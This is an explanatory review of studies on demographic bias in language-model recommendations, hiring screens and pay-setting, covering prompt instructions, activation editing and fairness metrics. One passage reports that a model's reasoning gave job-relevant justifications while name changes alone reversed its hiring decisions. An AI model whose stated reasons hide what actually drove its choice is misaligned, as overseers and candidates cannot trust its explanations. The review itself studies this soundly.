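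The researchers tested GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on posts from Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit. They used six headers and ran each of the 54 combinations of model, platform and header 100 times, producing 5,400 lists. The models saw 540,000 posts and selected 54,000 of them. The paper incorrectly gives the larger figure as the number of selections.

The header strongly affected which posts the models chose. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the chosen posts averaged 0.095 above the pool when the models were asked for posts that would generate engagement, and 0.087 below it when they were asked for informative posts. The models preferred polarising posts under most headers, including "Rank these posts".

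In the Twitter/X results, the header also affected whose posts appeared. News here includes posts about social concerns. The first two columns of figures show the difference from the pool in percentage points.

| Header | News posts | Posts by left-leaning authors | Left-leaning authors' posts in a list of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | −9.2 | −0.1 | 1.8 |
| "Rank these posts" | +35.4 | +14.4 | 3.2 |
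| Likely to start a debate | +41.8 | +16.7 | 3.5 |

Left-leaning authors wrote 17.9 per cent of the posts in the pool and right-leaning authors 43.4 per cent. Averaged over all headers and models, the models over-represented left-leaning authors by 9.0 points and under-represented right-leaning ones by 4.2. (The paper's text gives the 16.7 points for debate as "+0.167 pp", which confuses a proportion with percentage points.)

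The political skew persisted in most cases, but asking for popular posts removed nearly all of the over-representation of left-leaning authors. Pagan and colleagues conclude that the skew largely persists across prompts and resists mitigation by prompting, although their appendix calls the header a strong moderator of political bias. They base the claim of resistance partly on the fact that political leaning varied a quarter as much across headers as average word length did. That is still substantial, because word length varied 16-fold.

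"Rank these posts" states no objective, yet the resulting rankings still favoured some authors over others. Researchers can therefore use the prompt as a baseline for measuring what an instruction changes, but not as the standard of fairness. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), in which models reranked suggested videos from YouTube, likewise describes prompt design as "a value-laden choice rather than a neutral default".

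### How a preference for topics becomes a skew between groups

In the table, left-leaning authors gained most under the headers that also brought in the most news, which suggests that topic could explain their gains. If these authors write more about news and social issues, a model that selects for those topics will pick them more often even without any information about their politics.

To look for such a pattern, the researchers trained a standard statistical model to predict which posts the language models would select, then measured how much each feature contributed to the predictions. Polarisation, topic and toxicity contributed most, while the post authors' gender, politics and minority status contributed very little. This fits the mechanism but doesn't prove it. When two features are correlated, as politics and topic are, most of the measured contribution can fall on one of them even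 if both matter.

The conference example illustrates what this would mean for an instruction. Suppose the forty abstracts have no names on them. Men wrote 28, half theoretical and half experimental, and women wrote the other 12, three theoretical and nine experimental. The table gives the expected number of women among ten speakers if gender affects selection only through topic.

| What the model chooses | Women expected |
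|---|---|
| Ten abstracts at random | 3.0 |
| Eight theoretical, two experimental | 2.2 |
| Five of each | 2.8 |
| Two theoretical, eight experimental | 3.5 |

If the model favours theory, adding "ignore gender" leaves the figure at 2.2, because the model wasn't using gender. Asking for equal numbers of theoretical and experimental talks raises it to 2.8, even though that instruction doesn't mention women. An employer who removes names from applications faces the same problem if the model favours experience that one group is more likely to have.

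Whether the organiser should change the mix of topics depends on whether the preference for theory suits the conference. If the conference is about theory, the organiser wants that preference, and the lower number of women reflects who submitted which abstracts. If the preference is only a tendency of the model, it has shifted exposure away from women for no good reason.

### Testing the mechanism with verified demographics

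The political labels in *Polarization by Default* make its evidence partly circular. Two language models inferred the politics of 279 authors from their profiles and posts, and the wording that led them to label an author left-leaning may also have led the recommending models to select the post. The labeling models also left more than a third of the posts in the pool without a political label.

The November 2026 study by Pagan and colleagues avoids this by using the survey answers of the people who wrote the posts. Every model received the same 100 pools under every header, which makes the headers easier to compare. The models again selected news disproportionately often when they received only text. Under "Rank these posts", the share of news was 27.6 percentage points higher among selected posts than among the rest.

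The political result changed, however. Averaged over the headers, the models over-represented authors on the left by 3.8 points and on the right by 2.6, and under-represented those in the centre by 4.9. The November study compares selected posts with rejected ones instead of with the whole pool, which makes its figures slightly larger. Measured against the whole pool, as in the earlier study, the advantage for the left would be about 3.4 points, down from 9.0. The November study therefore found a smaller over-representation of left-leaning authors and did not reproduce the under-representation of right-leaning authors. The studies differed in their authors, labels and version of Gemini, so it is unclear which difference changed the result. The survey panel was also older and more centrist than Twitter/X as a whole.

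Averaging across models can hide opposite effects. The request for popular posts produced almost no gender skew on average, but GPT-4o Mini favoured women by 6.6 points while the other two models favoured men. Under the debate header, all three favoured men. An organiser uses one model at a time, so the average is a poor predictor of the list they will get.

Even without follower counts, the models tended to select people who already had large audiences. Selected posts came from authors with an average of about 57,000 followers, compared with 6,300 for rejected posts. When the researchers showed the models likes and retweets, the average for selected posts rose to about 116,000. The median author had 133 followers, so a few very large accounts pull these averages up. Still, giving a model evidence of popularity is likely to concentrate exposure further, whatever instruction it receives about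 groups.

The researchers also told the models each author's gender, age, race, politics and other characteristics. This changed the selections little compared with showing the engagement and follower figures alone. If the models make little use of identity even when they have it, an instruction to ignore it would have little effect. The researchers didn't test such an instruction. They also added the characteristics only when the models already had the engagement and follower figures, so the effect of adding them to the text alone is unknown.

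Pagan and colleagues tested how much of the skew the posts' content could explain. They compared each selected post with the others in its pool, first using only the author's characteristics and then adding topic, length, tone and style. Before content was added, 78 associations between a demographic category and selection by a particular model were significant. Adding it shrank them by a median of 32.8 per cent. Twenty-five were no longer significant, and three reversed direction.

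Content therefore accounts for part of the skew, but most of the associations remained. The rest may come from aspects of language that the researchers didn't measure, or from clues to identity in the text. When the researchers asked the models to guess authors' characteristics from single posts, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini mostly refused. Claude was right about race 79 per cent of the time, no better than always guessing "White". But a model may use a clue in ranking that it doesn't report when asked.

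Pagan and colleagues also caution that the adjustment is descriptive and doesn't establish cause, so the skew would not necessarily fall by 32.8 per cent if a model stopped preferring news. Older authors, for instance, may write more about news and also write in a style the models like, so they could keep much of their advantage even if a model chose more varied topics. A direct test would add an instruction such as "cover a wide range of topics", keep the pools the same, and measure each group's exposure with and without the instruction. Both studies of posts asked models to list ten posts in order of relevance but counted only whose posts were chosen, so the test would also need to weight the results by rank.

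## Whether an instruction still works in new settings

Asking for neutral treatment had small or inconsistent effects in the experiments with supplied pools, as with the notes about gender in the citation study. An earlier test had much more encouraging results. For Anthropic's *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Alex Tamkin and colleagues had a language model write short scenarios requiring a decision about a person, such as whether to offer a job, pay an insurance claim or grant a visa. They varied only the person's demographic details.

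Without an added instruction, Claude 2.0 discriminated in some of these settings, sometimes against historically disadvantaged groups and sometimes in their favour. Short instructions stressing that demographic details must not affect the decision removed most of the difference. Anthropic (2023) wrote in a policy memo that simple prompting could "nearly eliminate discriminatory outputs" for these decisions, though the company did not endorse automating them.

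A one-paragraph scenario leaves out most of what a real request contains. A recruiter would paste in a long résumé, describe the company and say how few places are available. An instruction that works in the short scenario may not work once these details are added.

### Real résumés and a company's careers page

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this with about 120 real information technology résumés. (Marks works at Anthropic, which makes one of the model families tested.) They varied the names and pronouns on each résumé to signal a Black or White, male or female candidate, then asked the model whether to interview the person. Because the rest of the résumé stayed the same, any consistent gap in interview rates came from the names and pronouns.

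Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias:

- A legal reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal.
- A two-way warning, adapted from the Anthropic study, which forbids discrimination both against and in favour of disadvantaged groups.
- An assumption check, which asks the model to look for hidden assumptions and for requirements that might exclude protected groups without good reason.
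- A long statement on fairness, which tells the model to rely on job-relevant evidence and warns that even well-meaning systems can favour one group.

In the simple setting, the gaps were mostly close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then kept the instructions the same but added a company name, job locations and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. The table shows the gaps for Meta in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers favour Black candidates or women.

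| Model | Race gap, simple | Race gap, Meta text | Gender gap, simple | Gender gap, Meta text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

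Mistral's race gap rose from under 2 points to over 11, and the three commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Gemma-2 27B changed much less. GPT-4o already favoured women by almost 4 points in the simple setting, so the instructions had not fully worked there either.

The experiment never ran the prompts without an instruction, so it shows that large gaps can appear despite one, but not whether the gaps would have been larger or smaller without it. The instructions might have caused part of the preference for Black and female candidates, since the assumption check invites the model to give excluded groups the benefit of the doubt. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gaps remained under the two-way warning, which explicitly forbids such favouritism.

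No instruction worked best for every model. These are the race gaps with the Meta text, in points:

| Instruction | Mistral | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reminder | 14.4 | 11.3 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Two-way warning | 4.1 | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Assumption check | 14.9 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Long statement | 13.0 | 9.6 | 11.3 | 8.3 |

The legal reminder left the smallest gap for GPT-4o and the largest for Claude. Each figure is based on at most 240 decisions per group, so differences of a few points may be chance. Even so, someone who chose the best instruction for GPT-4o would have had no reason to expect the same result with Claude.

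### Why the gaps favoured Black and female candidates

Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity might have combined with the instructions to push the models towards under-represented groups. They deleted the part about accessibility and engagement from the text and repeated the test on the three commercial models. The preference stayed about the same size. It also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir, a data analysis company.

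However, the deletion was incomplete. The shortened text still included the principle "Serve everyone" and a line about levelling the playing field, and the General Motors and Palantir texts both mention inclusion or varied backgrounds. A company text with no such language would be a stronger test.

The direction of the bias varies between studies. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports a large randomised experiment in which five leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. An instruction to take extra care with Black applicants could therefore reduce the gap in one setting and widen it in another.

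### Stricter selection, larger gaps

The format of the answer also mattered. When Karvonen and Marks asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before each decision, the race gap shrank. When they added that only candidates in roughly the top 10 per cent should get an interview, it grew again. They conclude that such interactions are unpredictable. The acceptance rates in their appendix suggest a simpler pattern, shown here for the two models that they tested in all four settings:

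| Setting | Gemini: share interviewed | Gemini: race gap | GPT-4o: share interviewed | GPT-4o: race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80% | 0.5 | 75% | 1.1 |
| Meta text | 49% | 8.4 | 59% | 6.6 |
| Meta text, reasons first | 87% | 0.2 | 80% | 3.8 |
| Meta text, reasons first, top 10% rule | 47% | 7.2 | 20% | 4.6 |

The gaps were smaller when the model accepted most candidates. If four in five get an interview, few résumés are close to the cutoff, so a name can change few decisions. Stricter selection puts more résumés near the cutoff. Tests with lenient screening, including the simple setting here, may therefore make an instruction look more effective than it is.

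Leniency doesn't explain the whole increase in the gap. Odds, the number accepted divided by the number rejected, are less affected by a high acceptance rate. For Mistral, the odds of an interview were 1.2 times as high for Black candidates as for White ones in the simple setting, and 1.6 times as high with the Meta text. The bias itself seems to have grown, though by less than the jump from 2 to 11 points suggests.

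Karvonen and Marks describe the results with reasoning as showing no measurable bias, but this description fits only Gemini well. GPT-4o favoured Black candidates under all four instructions. When few candidates pass, even a small gap in percentage points can be a large relative difference. With the assumption check and the top 10 per cent rule, GPT-4o accepted 12.6 per cent of Black candidates for interview, twice the rate for White candidates (6.3 per cent).

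The conference organiser must be more selective, since ten places for forty people means accepting a quarter. An instruction that the organiser tested by asking "Is this person a suitable speaker?" could have a different effect when the model has to choose ten people.

### Reasons that never mention race or gender

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations for references to race or gender, first by keyword and then with GPT-4o as a reviewer. They found none, even in settings where the interview rates clearly differed, so reading the explanations would not have revealed the problem.

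They also examined Claude Sonnet 4 in its reasoning mode, where it works through a problem at length before answering. For 63 résumés, changing the name and pronouns reversed the decision, and none of the reasoning mentioned demographics. In one pair, the model treated "Tamika Williams" as having transferable skills despite a career in government and the military. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because of that career.

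An organiser who asks a model to confirm that it followed a fairness instruction may therefore get a sensible explanation for a biased list.

### Interviews are access, not exposure

Interview rates measure who gets onto a shortlist but not where they rank on it, because the models judged each résumé separately and never put the candidates in order.

Suppose 20 Black and 20 White candidates apply, and Mistral screens them at its average rates with the Meta text. About nine Black and seven White candidates pass. Black candidates make up 56 per cent of the shortlist, but their exposure share under the logarithmic weight ranges from 40 per cent if they are all ranked last to 70 per cent if they are all ranked first. The order matters if the recruiter stops after the first few good interviews, and the experiment provides no evidence about that case.

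### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Because the instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the models from using race and gender in the first place. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Some concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, so text about men tends to lie further along a "gender" direction than text about women. The researchers located these directions and neutralised them in four steps:

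1. They ran the Anthropic study's synthetic scenarios through the model and averaged the activations for each group, layer by layer.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, then rescaled the result to give a direction u with a length of one.
3. They calculated the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
4. While the model read a résumé and answered, they moved every activation v to the midpoint:

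v′ = v − Σ (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction u, and the sum covers race and gender. If text about men averages 3 on the gender direction and text about women averages −1, the midpoint is 1. An activation at 2.5 moves to 1, whatever name is on the résumé, and keeps its position in every direction perpendicular to u.

The edit requires access to the model's internal calculations, so the researchers tested it only on the four open models. The prompts still included the four instructions. The next table shows the results with the Meta text. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

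| Model | Race gap before | Race gap after | Change in MMLU score | Share interviewed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 40% → 33% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 | 54% → 67% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 | 83% → 87% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 80% → 79% |

The average race gaps nearly disappeared, a much better result than any of the instructions achieved consistently. The edit also worked when the researchers removed the names and signalled race only through a college alumni network. Before the edit, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured candidates linked to the historically Black universities Howard and Morehouse over those linked to Georgetown and Emory by 7.6 points. After it, they favoured the Georgetown and Emory candidates by 1.0 and 2.1 points. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that colleges also signal prestige and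 region, but the edit targeted race and gender and removed most of the gap, which suggests that race played a part.

The abstract's claim that the remaining bias is always below 2.5 per cent is true only of averages over four instructions, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With the assumption check, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

The edit also changed how lenient some models were. Gemma-3 12B accepted 48 per cent of White candidates and 59 per cent of Black candidates before the edit, and 67 per cent of candidates after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute the shifts in acceptance with the Meta text mainly to the correction of bias, but that doesn't fit this model, because closing the gap alone would have produced a rate between the first two figures. MMLU doesn't measure whether the edited model chose better or worse candidates, and the study had no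 record of who would have done the job well.

### When the internal signal falls and the lists diverge

*Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, August 2026) gives a reason for caution about this approach. It introduced FairGap, a benchmark that measures what happens inside a model as well as what the model recommends. The researchers gave models a user's history of films, books or games and asked for ten recommendations, then changed only one sentence, such as "The user is a woman" to "The user is a man".

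The benchmark compares the two lists using rank-biased overlap. A score of 0 means identical lists, and higher scores mean greater differences. For the internal comparison, the benchmark measures the angle between the model's activations for the two prompts.

To reduce the internal difference, Lu and colleagues removed the gender direction from the five layers where it separated the two prompts most. This worked in all three conditions they measured, but the lists became less alike:

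| Model and recommendations | Internal difference, before and after | Difference between lists, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.0032 → 0.0019 | 0.38 → 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.0068 → 0.0009 | 0.40 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.0011 → 0.0001 | 0.36 → 0.76 |

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different models and different edits. Karvonen and Marks moved activations to a midpoint, in every layer and throughout the answer. Lu and colleagues removed the direction entirely, but in only five layers and only while the model read the prompt. Karvonen and Marks found in early trials that removing directions entirely badly damaged the Gemma-3 models, so Lu and colleagues' edit may have disturbed the Qwen models too.

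The tasks also differ in that a small disturbance can change a list of ten films in many more ways than it can change a yes-or-no decision. Removing a random direction from the same layers would help show whether the lists diverged because the gender direction was missing or because any such edit disrupts the model's output.

FairGap also concerns fairness to users, and its list score doesn't indicate whether women or men received worse recommendations. It shows that a smaller internal signal doesn't guarantee fairer output, so anyone who edits a model to make it choose speakers fairly still has to measure the speakers' exposure.

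Lu and colleagues recommend changing the prompt instead, but their evidence is weak. The improvements in their table appear to come from an assumed reduction of about 5 per cent. The improved prompt they had in mind was optimised to match users' tastes and contained no fairness instruction.

### An instruction that worked for location but not for age

A wording that works for one characteristic may fail for another. In *When AI Sets Wages*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-nuai asked eight models to set hourly rates for 60,000 profiles from a freelancing platform. They changed only a freelancer's stated location, age or name, then tested two instructions. One was a polite request not to use the characteristic. The other, headed "IMPORTANT", said the characteristic should not affect the rate in any way and told the model to price everyone the same.

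These are the results for GPT-4o. The location figures come from profiles of freelancers in the Philippines.

| Difference in recommended rate | No instruction | Polite request | Emphatic instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States over the Philippines | 106.6% | 54.1% | 24.7% |
| Age 60 over age 22 | 46.0% | 46.9% | 42.6% |

The instructions cut the location gap by more than three quarters but hardly affected the age gap. Cohen and colleagues suggest that age bias is more deeply embedded in the models' training.

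The prompt may also explain the difference. The researchers asked the model to set a rate based on the freelancer's services, skills, experience and location. Before testing age, they had removed all signs of experience from the profiles, such as graduation years and time in the job. Age was then one of the few remaining clues to experience, which the model had to consider when setting the rate. Telling the model to ignore age therefore conflicts with asking it to reward experience, whereas telling it to ignore location only removes one of the listed criteria. Stating the same number of years' experience in each profile would show how much of the gap is due to age itself.

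The form of the answer may also matter. SBAM's *Implications of AI in Compensation*, a business association's summary, reports that a study asking for annual salaries instead of hourly rates found that models favoured people in their late thirties. An instruction not to favour older people would address the wrong bias in that setting.

A short instruction can also create a gap between men's and women's rates. GPT-4o recommended similar rates for both, and asking it to adjust the rate according to gender changed little. But when the researchers stated that men charge much more for this type of work and told the model to price accordingly, it set men's rates 19.8 per cent above women's. With the reverse claim, it set women's rates 22.2 per cent above men's. The model responded when the prompt included a claim about which gender charges more, much as shopping models responded to a claim about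 which retailer is cheap.

These experiments measured pay, so they can't show who would be hired or seen. A higher recommended rate might even reduce a freelancer's exposure on a platform where clients sort by price.

### Moving the line to another part of the prompt

An instruction can also reach the model from different places. The organiser types it into the conversation, but a company that runs a speaker-finding service would probably put it in the system prompt, which is standing text that the model receives before the user's message. The system prompt generally takes priority over that message, and users usually can't see it.

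Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested whether it matters if information about a person's demographic group appears in the system prompt or the user's message. They gave six commercial models this information for 50 groups, then had the models describe groups of people and rank them in 40 scenarios about allocating resources. All six models produced more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt, and position had a greater effect in larger models. Putting the information in the system prompt could also move the rankings further from those the models gave without any demographic information.

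Neumann and colleagues showed that the same words can have different effects in the system prompt and in the user's message. They moved information about people, not a fairness instruction, so their results don't show which position would make an instruction more effective. If the speaker-finding service moves a successful line from the user's message to its system prompt, it should test the line again.

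Hidden system prompts also complicate measurement. An instruction might appear useless in a chatbot because the company's prompt already includes a similar one or contradicts it. Researchers who use a model through a programming interface can write their own system prompt, which gives them more control but makes their results less representative of what chatbot users see.

### Over a conversation and on a new model

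Tests of instructions usually cover a single answer, while organisers tend to follow up by asking for three more names, a replacement for a speaker who declined, then someone better known. Neumann and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that models often struggle to keep to complex constraints in longer dialogues. The instruction's effect could weaken as newer text accumulates after it, and a request for "someone better known" works against it. But the effect could also strengthen, because a balanced first list stays in the conversation and may serve as a model for later ones.

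Earlier messages can also change a model's answers by revealing who the user is. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or race to seven models. These included names, explicit statements and previous conversations. Average answers were similar across the six, but the differences between groups varied, and explicit statements generally produced more bias than subtler cues.

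In one example, Gemma-3 27B answered yes to a health question from a user with no stated identity, but no to everyone who stated their gender in the message, whatever it was. When names were the only cue, it answered yes to men and no to women, and when previous conversations were the cue, it answered yes to everyone. A study that used only one of these cues could have found a gender bias or none, depending on the cue.

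Weeber and colleagues varied the user's identity, not the candidates', and didn't test fairness instructions. Still, an instruction that removes a gap when the prompt says "the candidate is a woman" may not remove it when the model infers gender from a name or writing style.

To test whether an instruction keeps working later in a conversation, a researcher could give it once, ask the model to list people from a fixed pool, and ask again after five and ten more turns. Comparable conversations without the instruction would show how much the lists change anyway, and conversations that repeat the instruction with every request would show how much reminders help. A fixed pool matters because a model naming people from memory may run out of well-known women, which would look as if the instruction had stopped working.

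The same problem arises when the model changes. The models in the résumé and pay studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact gaps measured there are a poor guide to what an organiser would get today. More capable models don't necessarily follow such instructions better. The mild instruction to disregard prestige seemed to backfire on the three strongest models in that test.

Measuring an instruction's effect after a model upgrade requires rerunning the prompt both with and without the instruction. Suppose the instruction raised women's exposure share from 15 to 27 per cent on the old model, and the new model gives 25 per cent without it and 29 per cent with it. Women's share in the instructed lists has risen by 2 points, but the instruction's effect has fallen from 12 points to 4.

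## Fairness instructions and the jobs a user is shown

When a physicist asks a model which jobs to apply for, the question is which jobs each user sees rather than who gets recommended. Suppose the model suggests laboratory director posts to a user it takes for a man, and teaching posts to a user with the same record whom it takes for a woman. An instruction such as "do not let gender affect your answer" might make the two lists more similar.

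### Job and news lists with a hint about the user

In an experiment from March 2026, researchers tested three instructions of this kind on three small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models recommended jobs to 300 users from a job-recommendation contest and articles to 300 readers of Microsoft's news service. The prompts included either a pronoun ("her", "him" or "them") as a hint of the user's gender or one of six social roles as a hint of their age.

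The researchers compared three instructions with a plain prompt. One gave the model a role meant to make it fairer, another told it to avoid bias in general, and the third told it to avoid bias on a named attribute, such as gender. The researchers did not compare these with a neutral line of similar length.

### Scoring fairness by similarity

The researchers scored fairness with a method from *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2023). Zhang's team asked ChatGPT for 20 songs or films on behalf of a fan of a given singer or director. They then repeated each request, adding a detail such as the fan's religion or age, and compared the two lists.

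For each description a, the method averages the similarity between the lists made with it and the neutral lists made without it:

S(a) = average of similarity(list with a, neutral list)

It then measures how much these averages differ:

Range = (largest S(a)) − (smallest S(a))

Spread = √( (1/n) × Σ (S(a) − S̄)² )

Here n is the number of descriptions and S̄ is the mean of their averages. The papers call the range SNSR and the spread SNSV. The V stands for variance, although the formula gives a standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues read higher values as greater unfairness, because a higher value means that mentioning some identities changes the list more than mentioning others does.

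Similarity can be the Jaccard overlap used earlier for reruns, or a measure that takes rank into account. One such measure, SERP, weights each shared item by its place in the list made with the description. In a list of ten, the weight falls steadily from 18 per cent for first place to 2 per cent for tenth. Swapping two shared items doesn't change the SERP score, so another measure, PRAG, also checks whether pairs of items come in the same order in both lists.

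The 2026 experiment used all three, plus BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning. This is useful for jobs because "software developer" and "programmer" are different titles for much the same work.

### Large gains for age, mixed results for gender

The table shows the spread in Jaccard overlap, where lower is supposed to mean fairer.

| Recommendations and hint | Model | No instruction | Role | Avoid bias | Avoid bias on named attribute |
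|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, age | Gemma | 0.242 | 0.156 | 0.200 | 0.151 |
| | Llama | 0.208 | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| | Mistral | 0.146 | 0.147 | 0.114 | 0.119 |
| Jobs, gender | Gemma | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.071 | 0.080 |
| | Llama | 0.034 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| | Mistral | 0.047 | 0.073 | 0.053 | 0.033 |
| News, gender | Gemma | 0.092 | 0.116 | 0.060 | 0.090 |
| | Llama | 0.062 | 0.051 | 0.028 | 0.039 |
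| | Mistral | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.039 |

According to the abstract, the instructions improved fairness by up to 74 per cent. That figure is for Llama's job recommendations by age, where the general instruction cut the spread from 0.208 to 0.054. With BERTScore as the similarity measure, the same instruction only halved the spread, from 0.151 to 0.076.

For gender, most of the instructions increased the spread in job recommendations. Gemma's Jaccard range rose from 0.061 without an instruction to between 0.167 and 0.180 with each of the three instructions. For Llama and Mistral, the role and the general instruction also increased the spread, and only the instruction naming the attribute reduced it. The researchers list the general instruction among the best for these two models on jobs, but for gender it did worse than no instruction.

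Some of the smaller differences could be chance. Suppose a user's overlap typically varies by 0.25 around the average. With 300 users and independent errors, the range across three pronouns would be about 0.02 even if pronouns had no effect, and the range across six social roles would be about 0.04 even if roles had none. The increase for Gemma is far larger than either. Age and gender scores also aren't directly comparable, because a range tends to grow with the number of categories.

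The researchers describe the recommendations as about as effective with the instructions as without them, but Llama, which had the largest gain in fairness, lost some effectiveness.

### A perfect score for very different lists

The range and the spread measure whether every hint changes the list by the same amount. They don't measure how large that amount is. Suppose the physicist's neutral list has ten jobs, and the model makes three more lists of ten, one for each pronoun:

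| Jobs shared with the neutral list ("her", "him", "them") | Jaccard overlaps | Range | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 9, 9 | 0.33, 0.82, 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 0.82, 0.82, 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows both get a perfect score, although in the last row any pronoun replaces nine of the ten jobs. A perfect score also doesn't mean that women and men see similar jobs. If the list for "her" keeps the first five jobs on the neutral list and the list for "him" keeps the last five, both overlaps with the neutral list are 0.33 and the score is perfect, but the two lists may have no job in common.

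The researchers point out this limitation, which affects their own results. For age on news, the Jaccard range never exceeded 0.011 for any model or prompt, which looks almost perfectly fair, but the lists made with and without the age hint were very different. An instruction could hardly improve such a score, and a reader who saw only the score would conclude that there was nothing to fix.

Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, show how far the range and the overlap can diverge. They trained a version of Llama 3 8B to recommend films to 4,995 users. The average overlap with the neutral list was 0.83 when the prompt included the user's gender and 0.82 when it included age. By that measure, the model was about equally sensitive to both, but the range was 0.052 for gender and only 0.002 for age.

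After the model was trained on equal numbers of examples from younger and older users, the overlap for age rose slightly, meaning the lists were closer to the neutral ones. But the range rose to 0.008, which is a worse fairness score.

Comparing the lists for two identities directly is more informative. Goksu and colleagues found that, with the same viewing history, the lists for "male" and "female" had an overlap of 0.81, or about nine films in ten. Rewording the request without mentioning identity gave an overlap of 0.75 in a closely related version of the model. Rewording a request can therefore alter a list more than changing the gender does.

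High overlap isn't enough either. Goksu and colleagues warn that a model can look insensitive to identity because it recommends poorly. A model that recommends the same ten popular films to everyone would have perfect overlap but be of little use. Conversely, Ma and colleagues caution that different lists aren't necessarily unfair, since they may reflect chance or real differences in preference.

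### A fairness instruction for film recommendations

Measuring the average distance between lists avoids giving a perfect score to very different lists. *Reproducing FACTER* (Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare a fixed fairness instruction with a neutral prompt. Llama 3 8B ranked 40 candidate films for each user, and the researchers measured how much the recommendations changed when they altered the user's stated gender, age and occupation.

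On the MovieLens dataset, the distance was 0.533 with the neutral prompt and 0.534 with the fairness instruction. On Amazon reviews it fell from 0.715 to 0.681, but those users' demographics were artificially assigned, and the scores varied by almost as much between repeated runs. The instruction therefore had little or no effect on how much a stated identity changed the list. This doesn't contradict the large gains for age on jobs, which were gains in how evenly the hints affected the lists. The tasks, prompts and instructions also differed.

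The study's main purpose was to reproduce FACTER, a 2025 method that adds instructions as it finds problems. For example, if it repeatedly flags romance films recommended to women, it adds a rule to avoid that pairing. It counts a violation when a recommendation's score passes a threshold, which rises after each violation.

By the method's own count, violations on MovieLens fell from 42.7 to 9.0 when the model named films freely. With the threshold fixed at its starting value, they fell only to 35.3, so most of the apparent improvement came from the change in threshold. The average distance between lists rose from 0.667 to 0.702, so the added rules may have made the recommendations depend more on identity.

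Miró López-Feliu and colleagues also report a score called SNSR, but they define it as the largest distance between the average recommendations for any two groups. Zhang and colleagues define SNSR as a range, so the values can't be compared across the papers.

### When the instruction makes gender more important

An instruction can also lead a model to tailor a list to a group more than it would without the instruction. The job and news study calls this over-adjustment and detects it by comparing the numbers of male and female words, such as "his" and "her", in the recommended headlines. This comparison was possible only for news, because job titles seldom contain gendered words.

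The general instruction to avoid bias produced the most balanced wording across models and pronouns, and the instruction that named the attribute produced the least balanced wording. When the prompt called the user "her", headlines contained a disproportionate number of female words, and a manual check found more stories about women's achievements and women's sport. The lists for "him" and "them" stayed largely the same.

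The researchers suggest this happened because the instruction mentioned gender explicitly. A pronoun is a minor detail in a request for news, but a sentence about gender bias makes the pronoun look relevant. The model may then try to be fair to a woman by finding news about women, which is the kind of dependence on gender the instruction was meant to prevent.

The spread score doesn't reliably show this. When the instruction named the attribute, the spread for gender on news fell from 0.062 to 0.039 for Llama but rose from 0.016 to 0.039 for Mistral. On jobs, the same instruction gave the best gender scores for both models. Without a measure of content, we can't tell whether those job lists became more alike in substance or shifted towards jobs that the models associate with women.

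All three models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may be less prone to over-adjustment. The result is still a reason to read some of the recommended items and not only score the lists.

### Wanted adaptation and stereotyping

A user who writes "I'd like to find a research group with other women in it" wants the model to take gender into account. A user whose prompt includes the word "her" has given no sign of wanting this. Adapting the list to gender may serve the first user well but stereotype the second, so measuring how similar the lists are isn't enough to tell which answer is fairer.

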